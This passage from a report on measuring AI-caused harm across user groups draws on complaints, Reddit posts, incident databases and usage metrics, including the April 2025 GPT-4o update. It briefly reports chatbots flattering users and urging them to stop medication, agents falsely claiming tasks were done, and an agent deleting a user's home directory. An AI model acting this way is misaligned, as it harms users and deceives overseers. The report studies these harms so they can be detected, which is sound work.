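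These counts weren't adjusted for the number of patients taking each drug, so reports per patient could have been falling even when the totals stayed level. However, Hoffman and colleagues cite a study that adjusted for usage and found no such peak either. A peak may depend on local practice. In Japan, according to *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan*, company representatives visit health professionals every two to four weeks during a drug's first six months on sale. *Diverging Safety Signals* found a Weber effect for only one of three drugs for the same muscle-wasting disease. An operator therefore can't use a standard launch curve to correct complaints about a new agent.

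### Estimating reporting rates from duplicates

When a city receives few reports from a neighbourhood, it can't tell whether the neighbourhood has few problems or few people who report them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) describes a way to separate the two without knowing how many problems exist. The first report of a fallen branch establishes that the branch is there. Further reports from other people show how quickly residents there report that kind of problem.

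The method assumes that reports of an existing problem arrive independently at a steady rate, λ. The clock starts at the first report, which is not counted, and stops when the city inspects the problem or after a fixed limit, such as 100 days. In the simplest version, the estimate is:

λ = number of duplicate reports ÷ total time on the clock

Suppose 100 problems are each observed for ten days and receive 50 duplicate reports in total. The reporting rate λ is then 50 ÷ 1,000 problem-days, or 0.05 a day, and the average wait for a first report is 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20 days. A problem that lasts 30 days has a probability of e^(−0.05 × 30), or 22%, of never being reported. Counting first reports would bias the estimate upwards, most where people seldom report, because every recorded problem has a first report by definition.

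Liu and colleagues applied a regression version of the method to 81,638 incidents involving New York's street trees. They estimated that a typical hazard was first reported after 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Residents of some neighbourhoods reported similar problems three times as fast as residents of others. Reporting was faster in denser areas and in those with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents. Reporting speed also varied widely between neighbourhoods in Chicago, though some of the demographic patterns were different.

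The raw number of duplicates would have misled the city. Manhattan had 1.12 reports per incident and Queens 1.31, partly because inspectors usually reached problems in Manhattan sooner, which left less time for duplicate reports.

Liu and colleagues checked the estimates against damage from a tropical storm in August 2020, because they knew roughly when those trees had fallen. When they grouped incidents into 30 bins by predicted delay, the correlation between average predicted and actual delays was 0.88, but for individual incidents it was only 0.20. The method is therefore much better at comparing groups of incidents than at dating any one of them. The model also treated about two-thirds of incidents as a type that can never receive a second report, such as a personal request for a tree, so the estimated rates depend heavily on the remaining third.

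### Which fraud victims complain

In a few fraud cases, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the company's own list of customers, so the number of victims is known. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018) compared such lists with complaints in nine cases. The complaint rate ranged from 0.35 to 144 per 1,000 victims and was generally much higher where people had lost more money.

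Raval then compared zip codes, adjusting for income, education, age and other factors. Complaints per victim fell by 61% as the share of Black residents rose from 0% to 100%, and by 43% for the same rise in the share of Hispanic residents. In a case involving payday-loan applicants, majority-Black areas had 2.6 times the national average number of victims per resident but only 1.8 times the average number of complaints. An analyst who had only the complaints would have seen that these areas were harmed more than average, but would have underestimated by how much.

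The gaps persisted in cases where people lost more than $2,000, so victims' failure to notice the loss probably doesn't explain them. Raval finds limited support for another explanation, lower trust in society at large. However, the data describe areas rather than individuals, and Raval included only cases with at least 150 complaints.

Surveys of individuals show less clear differences between groups. Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, used FTC surveys from 2005, 2011 and 2017 and found that more educated victims complained more often. Latino victims complained less often, but the overall differences between racial and ethnic groups were not statistically significant, and neither was any relationship with age. Anderson counted complaints to anybody beyond family and friends, while Raval studied complaints that had reached a database used by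 law enforcement, which may partly explain why their results differ.

About 45% of victims complained to someone, 30% to the seller or manufacturer, and less than 3% to a government body. If users of AI agents behave similarly, operators will receive many more complaints than regulators will.

### Ratings and complaints about AI systems

Few users rate what an AI system does. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers who used a coding agent inside Google. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of about 36,000 turns, and 2% of conversations included a rating. Software detected negative sentiment in about 7% of turns, more than ten times the share that developers rated. Nam and colleagues don't compare the developers who gave ratings with those who didn't, and professional developers at one company are a narrow group.

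Poorly designed feedback tools probably explain some of the silence. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 products that asked for feedback and found that the tools were often hard to find, confusingly worded and of little evident value to users. A button that sighted users struggle to find may be even harder to find with a screen reader, but the study didn't measure feedback rates by group and excluded products unavailable in English. *Feedback by Design* (2026) adds interviews with 16 people about what stops them from giving useful feedback to conversational agents. These interviews can identify obstacles but not how often each group meets them.

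Some people harmed by AI can't report it themselves. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports, including some from people who knew someone affected. These second-hand reports cover cases of suicide, and probably people who didn't believe anything was wrong. But all the reports were volunteered, without a count of all users, so they can't show how common these harms are.

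### Harms that users cannot see

A traveller whose agent books the wrong date will find out, but people may never know that their agent accepted a worse price than other customers get, or that a hiring agent silently rejected them. Directly relevant experiments have tested whether people notice when a weaker agent is representing them.

Less visible problems seem to draw fewer or slower reports. Liu and colleagues estimated that root, sewer and sidewalk problems in New York, which are often underground, went unreported for 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. In Anderson's surveys, 61% of people billed for something they never agreed to buy complained to someone, compared with fewer than 20% of those who bought a fraudulent computer repair, some of whom may have thought the repair was genuine. Harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a distinct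 event to report, as *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* points out.

Adjusting for under-reporting doesn't help when there are no reports. Detecting worse prices or silent rejections requires comparing prices paid or acceptance rates between similar people in different groups.

### Testing the remedies

For visible harms, an analyst has several ways to discover that the two groups in the opening example are equally harmed.

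Duplicate reports can reveal a difference in reporting rates only if many people encounter the same fault. Suppose a broken booking tool affects 500 users in each group. The quiet group might send about 10 reports and the vocal group about 30, and the reports after the first in each group would show that difference. But the same counts would appear if the groups were equally willing to report and the fault had affected three times as many people in the vocal group, so the analyst must assume equal exposure or measure it. An operator whose logs show everyone affected can calculate the reporting rate directly. Duplicates are therefore more useful to outsiders, such as people who study public bug trackers, an application Liu and colleagues suggest.

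Reports must also be independent and arrive at a steady rate. Duplicate reports would stop after a "we're working on it" notice and multiply after someone asked others on a forum to complain. Private harms, such as one person's wrongly closed account, produce no independent duplicates.

A random follow-up survey doesn't depend on anyone choosing to complain. If 2% of each group were harmed and 2,000 people in each answered, about 40 in each would describe a harm. The 95% interval for the relative risk would run from about 0.65 to 1.5, which rules out a threefold difference. For a harm that affects one user in 1,000, the same precision would take about 40,000 answers per group. The estimates are accurate only if harmed and unharmed people are equally likely to answer, and if they recognise and remember the harm. If harmed members of the quiet group were half as likely to answer as unharmed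 members, the survey would estimate their group's rate of harm at about 1% instead of 2%.

Prompting people to report can bring in more reports but may leave the ratio between the groups' reporting rates unchanged. *Amplifying Consumers' Voice* (Grosz and Raval, 2025) found that a redesign of the FTC's fraud website increased completed online complaints by 28%, mainly because more people finished the form. If both groups in the example responded that way, their reporting rates would rise to about 2.6% and 7.7%, and the vocal group would still appear to suffer three times as much harm. Prompts correct this bias only if they bring both groups to the same reporting rate without drawing more mistaken reports from one of them. Prompts may also have little effect. *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?* (Segec, Slattery and colleagues, 2020) found a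 gradual increase in reports but no immediate jump for any of 11 substances after the EU put them on a list for extra monitoring.

The remaining option is to estimate reporting rates from a harm whose frequency is known. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022) did this in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* by comparing spontaneous reports with reactions found through active surveillance, both per 10,000 daily doses. An agent's operator might use double charges. If the logs show 200 people double-charged in each group, and 4 of them in the quiet group and 12 in the vocal group complained, the reporting rates are 2% and 6%. Dividing the original 20 and 60 reports by these rates gives 1,000 harmed users in each group. Because the quiet group's rate is based on only four complaints, its figure could plausibly be anywhere from about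 400 to 3,600.

This remedy assumes that each group reports the known harm as readily as the unknown one. Raval's nine cases suggest that the reporting rate for one harm is a poor guide to the rate for another, since complaints per victim varied about 400-fold. Differences between groups may be somewhat more consistent. Complaints per victim fell as the Black share of an area rose in all nine cases, but the estimated fall ranged from 18% to 88%, so correcting for it could mean multiplying complaints by anything from 1.2 to 8. For the Hispanic share, the estimates ranged from a 73% fall to a 23% rise, so a correction based on a single case could go in the wrong direction.

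## Public posts and news databases as evidence of AI harm

Some people who never complain to a company describe what happened to them on a public forum, and journalists report cases that the victims cannot report themselves. Anyone can read this material, so researchers don't need a company's cooperation to study it. But posts and news stories don't include the number of users, and they seldom give a person's age, first language or disability. Most of the research so far concerns chatbots, with some recent evidence on agents.

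### An alert from a ChatGPT forum

Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, dated December 2022 to November 2025. They wanted to know whether a monitor could have spotted an unexpected social effect of the chatbot early. They used the same kind of betting test as the study of vaccine reports, but on topics instead of groups of people.

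Software first converts each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns 64 topics that let it approximately rebuild each post's list from only a few of them. A language model reads example posts and names each topic, so nobody has to list the topics in advance.

The monitor runs two kinds of test. One checks whether the topics still describe new posts well. If the error in rebuilding those posts from the topics rises more than 5% above its original level, the monitor learns a new set of topics from all the posts so far. This happened in September 2023, April 2024 and April 2025. The other checks whether a chosen topic takes up a larger share of each day's posts than before, with a tolerance of 5%.

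Suppose a topic has averaged 2% of posts, so the test allows for up to 2.1%, and its share then doubles to 4%. At the highest stake allowed, each day multiplies the evidence by 1 + (0.04 − 0.021) = 1.019. With a 10% false-alarm limit and one topic, the evidence must reach 10, which takes about 122 days. This is slow, but it makes the test hard to trigger with one viral story, since even a day when a fifth of all posts were about the topic would multiply the evidence by only 1.18.

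Dai and colleagues started one test in April 2024 on a topic the language model had named "emotional reliance on AI as therapist or confidant". The date of the alert depends on how many topics share the 10% limit.

| Topics monitored at once | Date of the therapy alert |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 October 2024 |
| 3 | 29 October 2024 |
| 10 | 14 November 2024 |
| 64 | 17 December 2024 |

Dai and colleagues give 29 October as their main result. All four dates fall months before April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o and the issue became widely known. However, OpenAI had discussed emotional reliance in a safety document in August 2024, and *The Washington Post* published an article on AI therapy four days before the alert. The monitor would have provided statistical evidence of a trend some people had already noticed.

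The earliest set of topics, which the monitor learned from the first 16 weeks of posts, included one about using ChatGPT as a therapist, but the test raised no therapy alert, even when that was the only topic monitored. Dai and colleagues suggest that the topic was too weak or failed to capture what later therapy posts were like. This is a problem for safety monitoring because a new harm will usually be rare in the posts from which the monitor learns its topics. The September 2023 set had only a broader topic, medical and psychological advice, but it would have raised an alert in February 2025 with three topics monitored.

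Hindsight also helped the researchers. They already knew from the full three years of data that therapy posts had grown from 0.7% of posts in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025, and they then picked the topic closest to therapy in each set by hand. A topic about gratitude towards ChatGPT would have raised an alert at about the same time, but the researchers doubt anyone would have thought it important. An analyst monitoring all 64 topics would not have had to choose one, but would probably have received many other alerts. In the retrospective analysis, about 20 of 86 topics grew over the three years, including error messages and the chatbot's memory features.

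The alert shows a change in what people posted about, which probably reflects a change in use, but it doesn't show harm. Of the posts about therapy but not companionship, 20% also told a story of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. A topic's share can also rise because people lose interest in other topics, and programming's share fell from 5.0% to 1.6% of posts over the period. Dai and colleagues found no sign that changes in the total number of posts explained the trends.

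Posts also reflect how strongly people feel. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30.5% of the forum's complaints about the new model involved emotional engagement, although OpenAI had estimated that such uses made up only about 2% of messages.

People who use a chatbot as a therapist are a subgroup defined by type of use. The monitor can track how much they post, but not whether they fare worse than other users or whether the teenagers among them fare worse than the adults.

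### What Reddit users describe as harm

In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, searched directly for harm from AI. They collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums between January 2025 and June 2026, and a language model identified about 575,000 that concerned such harm. The definition of harm included fears about AI if the poster expressed real distress, so the total is not a count of harmful events.

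The model summarised each post and extracted short concepts from it, such as "API token leaks". It then merged similar concepts in batches of 200, arranged the 20,000 most common merged concepts into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, and assigned every post to one or more of them. These categories resemble a first draft of the shared harm codes that agents lack, in terms close to users' own.

To check the filter, two researchers reviewed 50 posts it had accepted and 50 it had rejected. They agreed with 70% of the acceptances, which implies that around 170,000 of the 575,000 accepted posts do not describe an AI harm. Rowe and colleagues tolerated these false positives to miss fewer real cases, and expected the later steps to remove some of them.

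The filter reportedly caught 97% of the harm posts in the sample. This is probably too high for the full data, because the sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected posts, whereas the filter rejected roughly nine posts for each one it accepted. The 97% implies one missed harm post among the 50 rejections in the sample. At that rate, the filter would have caught about 80% of the harm posts in the full data and missed up to 100,000. One error is too little evidence for a firm estimate, but a larger check of the rejected posts would be worthwhile.

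Assigning the categories was also difficult. When the reviewers checked the labels on a sample of 60 posts, they initially agreed with each other on only 72% of the posts. After discussing their differences, they judged 89% of the labels to be correct.

General frustration was the most common category, at 45% of posts, followed by false or inaccurate output (16%) and psychological distress (14%). Rowe and colleagues compared their categories with an expert list of 24 AI risks from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their categories fully covered 13 of the risks and partly covered eight. The three they missed were abstract or society-wide concerns, such as the concentration of power.

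The posts also revealed some harms that the expert list lacked, several of which affected identifiable groups. Delivery drivers and paid data labellers described pay algorithms they found unpredictable and manipulative. Job applicants objected to automated interviews that didn't properly accommodate disabilities. Many of these people had not chosen to use the system that affected them, so an operator's user feedback could easily miss them.

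Posts about agents rose steeply in early 2026, as companies released agents that could operate a person's computer. One user came back to find that an agent had deleted their home directory. Other users described agents that said they had finished tasks when they had not, though users who never noticed such failures would not have posted about them.

The growth may look larger than it was. Rowe and colleagues chose the 1,000 forums with the highest share of harm posts in May and June 2026, the last two months of the study. This favours forums where such posts had recently increased over those where they had been common in early 2025 and then died down. Agents also had many more users by 2026, and the study did not measure exposure.

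Sudden spikes in posts are easier to interpret. About 8,500 posts expressed grief over the loss of an AI companion, with peaks in August 2025 and February 2026. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August, restored it after users objected, and retired it permanently in February. The close timing makes the withdrawals a likely cause of the peaks. Rowe and colleagues say the effects were visible within days, but they identified the spikes afterwards, not through live monitoring. More than half of the posts came from three forums.

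Both studies share Reddit's bias toward young, male, American and highly educated users. Rowe and colleagues also didn't test how well the language model handled non-English posts, so their data could easily miss an agent that fails mainly for Portuguese speakers.

### Why a rising count of incidents is hard to read

Two public databases collect news of harm from AI. Volunteers submit stories to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what to include. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an automated monitor that gathers news articles and uses language models to classify them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD monitor. It also found that 123 named people had made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database, so the database's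 contents depend heavily on what those people read.

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × chance that a harm is recorded

If use triples and journalists become twice as likely to cover each case, the number of reported cases triples even if harm per use halves (3 × 2 × ½ = 3).

Self-driving cars provide a real example. Crash reports that US companies must file rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 crashes per million miles. The 2025 mileage is uncertain because it depends partly on one company's publicity and an estimate of its market share, but the rate fairly clearly fell.

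News coverage adds another distortion. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database with the collisions that companies must report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. From January 2019 to February 2025, the correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, or at most 0.20 after allowing for reporting delays. The two sources differ in coverage, since the database also includes other states and seems to include Teslas with a human driver in charge. Still, the news-based counts were a very poor guide to when collisions rose or fell in California.

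The way a database groups its articles also affects how many cases it appears to contain. *A pragmatic classification framework* reports a search of the OECD monitor for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and articles about general trends left one case for 2024 and three for 2025, in which the paper counted four harms. Part of the problem is that the monitor can treat articles published more than four days apart as separate incidents.

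In the AI Incident Database, the same search found two matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. A language model also estimated the number of harms in each entry, and by that count the total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two broad entries, one about an OpenAI statement on its users and the other about chatbot characters on several platforms.

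### Estimating harm per conversation

Because these counts were poor, *A pragmatic classification framework* estimated harm and exposure separately. It defined exposure as the number of conversations in which US users sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, whether or not the person was later injured.

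| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant conversations | About 4 million | About 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | About 2.4 million | About 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

The number of harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds, but their share of all conversations fell by almost half. The paper calls this pattern "mitigating", meaning exposure is rising while harm per exposure is falling.

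The researchers based their estimate of exposure on ChatGPT's weekly user counts. They filled in missing months by assuming steady growth, used web traffic to scale the figures up to include other chatbots, and assumed that 18% of users were in the US. This gave 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the researchers applied that rate to every chatbot in both years.

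To estimate the rate of harmful responses, they used OpenAI's tests of how its models responded to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. They inferred from these tests that 60% of responses were harmful until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They assumed that other companies' chatbots improved at the same time and by the same amount.

The fall in the harmful share therefore comes entirely from OpenAI's test results. The 60% for 2024 is an assumption, and nobody observed the real conversations in either year. The tests used challenging cases, so they may overstate how often ordinary conversations went wrong. An error in the 0.15% figure matters less for the trend if the error is the same in both years, because it then changes harm and exposure by the same proportion.

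On these assumptions, the weekly number of harmful conversations rose until the summer of 2025 and then fell sharply. It was about 31,000 in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%) and about 29,000 in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). Comparing annual totals shows only a rise, and the paper acknowledges that its method cannot detect reversals within a period.

The researchers judged that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They drew many random values within these ranges and classified each result. The final weights were 58.6% for "mitigating", 9.8% for "escalating", in which both exposure and harm per exposure rise, and 31.6% for "unclassifiable". Harm per conversation falls in roughly four-fifths of the draws. The weights differ from these simple frequencies because the method moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the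 direction varies between draws. The error ranges are rough judgements, so the decimal places mean little.

For subgroups, the estimate's main limitation is that it pools all ages and all chatbots. According to the paper, this may hide differences, and most of the widely reported suicides involve teenagers. Chatbots that play characters are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users. The largest such service, Character.AI, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025.

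Suppose teenagers had 5% of the relevant conversations each year, and the harmful share of their conversations rose from 60% to 80%. If the share for adults fell from 60% to 31%, the overall share would still fall from 60% to 33%, as in the estimate. The paper suggests separate analyses of teenagers and of character-based services but does not carry them out.

The researchers also could not answer three of the five questions they tried with this method. They could not classify trends in AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, or investment scams that use deepfakes. In each case, they lacked a usable estimate of harm, exposure or both.

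### Classifying incidents by phase

Abraham and colleagues propose borrowing from public health, where officials often have to act before they have reliable case counts. They would place each type of incident in one of six phases instead of estimating its rate: no evidence that it has occurred, rare, rapidly expanding, established without effective controls, established but controlled, and rare because controls work. Each phase would come with a suggested response, such as closer monitoring or mandatory reporting.

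Abraham and colleagues' software corrects the news-based counts for delays in reporting and, where possible, for exposure and media attention, then assigns a phase based on the level of risk and its recent trend. For self-driving cars, the phases from the AI Incident Database matched those from California's official collision records in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. They conclude that software should inform a panel of experts rather than replace it.

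They support this with their own demonstration. By reading incident reports, they identified the start of one company's expansion in California in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023, and they say these events match important changes in the official data. But the test was not blind, because the same researchers had also analysed the official data, and they did not convene an independent panel.

In the analysis, the risk from deepfakes moved to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for 43 months. Under the standard rules, this counted as established but controlled, because the level was moderate and falling slightly. Abraham and colleagues chose "established without effective controls" in their main results because they had seen no evidence that any intervention had lastingly reduced the risk. That is a reasonable judgement, but another panel could have reached a different one from the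 same data.

Phases require less precise figures than the two-period method and lead more directly to a decision, but they make it easier to overlook a missing denominator, the measure of exposure. For deepfakes, the stand-in for exposure was the number of users who had bookmarked eight software projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Neither method has produced a separate result for any group of people. The AI Incident Database recorded between zero and four self-driving incidents a month, so splitting them by victims' age or disability would leave almost no incidents in each group to classify.

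### The subgroup questions that public sources can answer

Public posts are most useful for discovering what kinds of harm a group experiences. This works best when the group has its own forum, as delivery drivers and users of AI companions do. An operator could read a forum for blind people to learn how its agent fails with screen readers, then search its own logs for the same failures.

Public posts can also show whether a group's complaints changed after a release, as with the posts about lost companions. This comparison doesn't require a count of users if the group's size and posting habits stay about the same over a few weeks. It is less reliable over a year, or when news coverage prompts people to post. Forums also contain some AI-generated posts, which could create a false surge in complaints.

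An analyst could also compare the mix of complaints between groups. Suppose 60 of 400 complaints about agents on a forum for screen-reader users concern failed purchases, compared with 500 of 10,000 elsewhere. The shares are 15% and 5%, which gives a proportional reporting ratio of 3. Like other ratios of this kind, it could be high simply because screen-reader users rely on agents for more of their shopping. None of these studies has made this comparison for agents.

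Groups without their own forum are harder to study, because an analyst has to rely on what people reveal about themselves. The forum study found 2,253 posts about therapy in three years. If one in twenty of those posts had mentioned that the writer was under 18, there would have been about three a month, enough to detect only a very large change. A language model could guess the ages of the other writers, but its errors might be related to the harm, for example if it tended to mistake distressed adults for teenagers.

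Public sources alone cannot show whether one group suffers harm more often than another. The three cases left in the OECD data for 2025 justify an investigation. But to find out whether teenagers face a higher risk than adults, a researcher would also need to know how many teenagers use each chatbot and how often it responds badly to them.

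## Usage logs and business metrics as evidence

An AI system's operator has much of the data that public sources lack, including how many people use the system and what happened in each task. The operator also has business records, such as refunds and return visits, that can serve as proxy metrics, which are measurements used in place of a harm that nobody measures directly. A proxy metric works only if the operator knows whether harm raises or lowers it. In the best-documented case, an update to ChatGPT made the product worse, but the metrics improved.

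### Which way harm moves each metric

The directions in this table follow from how each record comes about. They are expectations, not measured results for agents.

| Metric | Harms that raise it | Harms that lower it | Harms that leave it unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average rating | Flattery; a false claim that a task is finished | A wrong booking that the user notices | A worse price than other customers get |
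| Retention (share of users who return) | Emotional dependence; botched work that takes several sessions to repair | Lost files, if the user gives up on the agent | Bad advice whose cost appears years later |
| Refunds | Duplicate or mistaken purchases | Wrongly refused refund requests | Leaked personal data |
| Repeat contacts about one problem | Unfinished tasks that the agent reports as done | Account closures that also block access to support | Silent rejection of a job applicant |
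| Escalations to staff | Failure to understand the user's language | Refusal to hand over an urgent case | A wrong answer that the user believes |
| Reversed actions | Wrongful cancellations | An update that hides the undo button from screen readers | Permanent deletion of files |
| Complaints | Visible losses that the user blames on the agent | An update that makes the complaint form unusable for some people | Harm to people who don't know an agent was involved |

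Harms that lower refunds or escalations are especially easy to miss, because operators want those numbers to fall. Suppose 900 Portuguese speakers a month are entitled to a refund. The agent used to pay 880 of them and pass 80 cases to staff. After an update, it misreads many requests, pays 600 people and passes on 20 cases. Refunds fall by 32% and escalations by 75%, which looks like a saving, but 280 more people a month don't get the money they are owed.

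Retention, or how often users come back, is poor evidence that they are doing well. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

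Reversed actions are probably the best of the seven for an agent, because each one concerns a specific task and nobody has to complain for it to be recorded. In the hospital study of an AI scribe, Dai and colleagues list clinicians' edit history among the information available. That history includes corrections of errors, such as a wrong dose, but also edits made only because a doctor disliked the scribe's phrasing.

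### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, although the case involved a chatbot, not an agent. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them even when they were wrong. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

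OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

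Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests, which generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares them with users of the old one on ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back every day.

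The contrary evidence came from expert testers, some of whom said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI wrote that some testers were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users. They also report, citing three employees, that the team opened an internal chat channel about sycophancy. Either way, the testers had no measurement to weigh against the A/B results. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, though its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

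The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Complaints appeared online immediately. Some joked about replies such as one saying a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential, but Dai and colleagues note that the chatbot also encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days and decided by Sunday that something was wrong with the model's behavior. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

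OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post-mortem, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. This is plausible because a thumbs-up records whether one answer pleased someone, and flattery often does. But neither post-mortem gives the ratings or reports an experiment that removed only the new reward, so we don't know how much that reward contributed. OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means something went wrong. An operator could reasonably treat low ratings as a warning without taking high ratings as evidence that nothing is wrong.

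Splitting the ratings by subgroup might not have revealed the harm. Suppose approval rises from 80% to 84% among most users and from 80% to 92% among people prone to delusions, because the chatbot agrees with them. The update would then look most successful in the group it harmed. Splitting data helps when an average hides harm to a small group, but not when the metric rises as people are harmed.

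The restored version, from March, had problems too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this included the March version. Dai and colleagues conclude that the late-April update could not be the whole explanation, because people on Reddit had described severe delusions that developed over weeks of conversation. An operator that only compares each release with the previous one will miss harm that both cause.

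Dai and colleagues also think it was lucky that this fault was so easy to notice. It seemed to affect everyone and produced funny or alarming screenshots. A fault that affects only a small group may never produce a popular post.

OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results look good, to add sycophancy tests, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But the commercial pressure remained, and in October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

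### Estimating harm from conversations

In spring 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for problems such as fraud, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, gave OpenAI's first estimates of how common such signs were. The middle column below applies these estimates to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

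| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate users | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. The two suicide figures also use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit indicators, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

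These figures describe users' apparent mental state, not harm caused by the chatbot. Many of the people who discussed suicide presumably had such thoughts already. OpenAI also estimated how often ChatGPT responded badly, which is closer to a measure of harm. After an update to GPT-5, the share of responses that did not fully meet OpenAI's guidelines fell by about 65% for suicide and for other mental health crises, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates in real use, so the remaining number of bad responses is unknown. It also did not report what happened to the users afterwards.

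OpenAI's test scores cannot fill this gap. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the updated model met the guidelines 92% of the time, while its predecessor did so 27% of the time. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, staff built the new mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases that existing models did not yet handle ideally. This probably exaggerates the improvement, because it selects for the older models' failures. In separate reviews, clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from GPT-4o.

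OpenAI did not break down the October estimates by age, sex or language. Some figures for teenagers followed in 2026, but they cover only how teenagers use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to it in a given week for learning, information, building skills or productivity. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), OpenAI later reported that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break. The average is of little use for understanding this last group, who may be the teenagers most at risk.

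According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news story based on Reuters, OpenAI also said that nearly half of teenagers paused or ended the chat within five minutes of a reminder to take a break. OpenAI offered this as a sign that its measures work, but many of those chats would have ended anyway. If chats at that point last another ten minutes on average and end at a steady rate, 39% will stop within five minutes without any reminder. To show that the reminder had an effect, OpenAI would need to compare its figure with the same figure for similar chats without a reminder.

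Estimates like these require someone to define the harm first, whereas Clio, a tool Anthropic built to study how people use its AI model Claude, looks for patterns nobody has defined. Dai and colleagues describe it as applying k-means clustering to a fixed batch of transcripts. In general, this method represents each transcript as a list of numbers and places a chosen number of centres among them. It assigns every transcript to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its transcripts, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Claude then names each group based on its contents.

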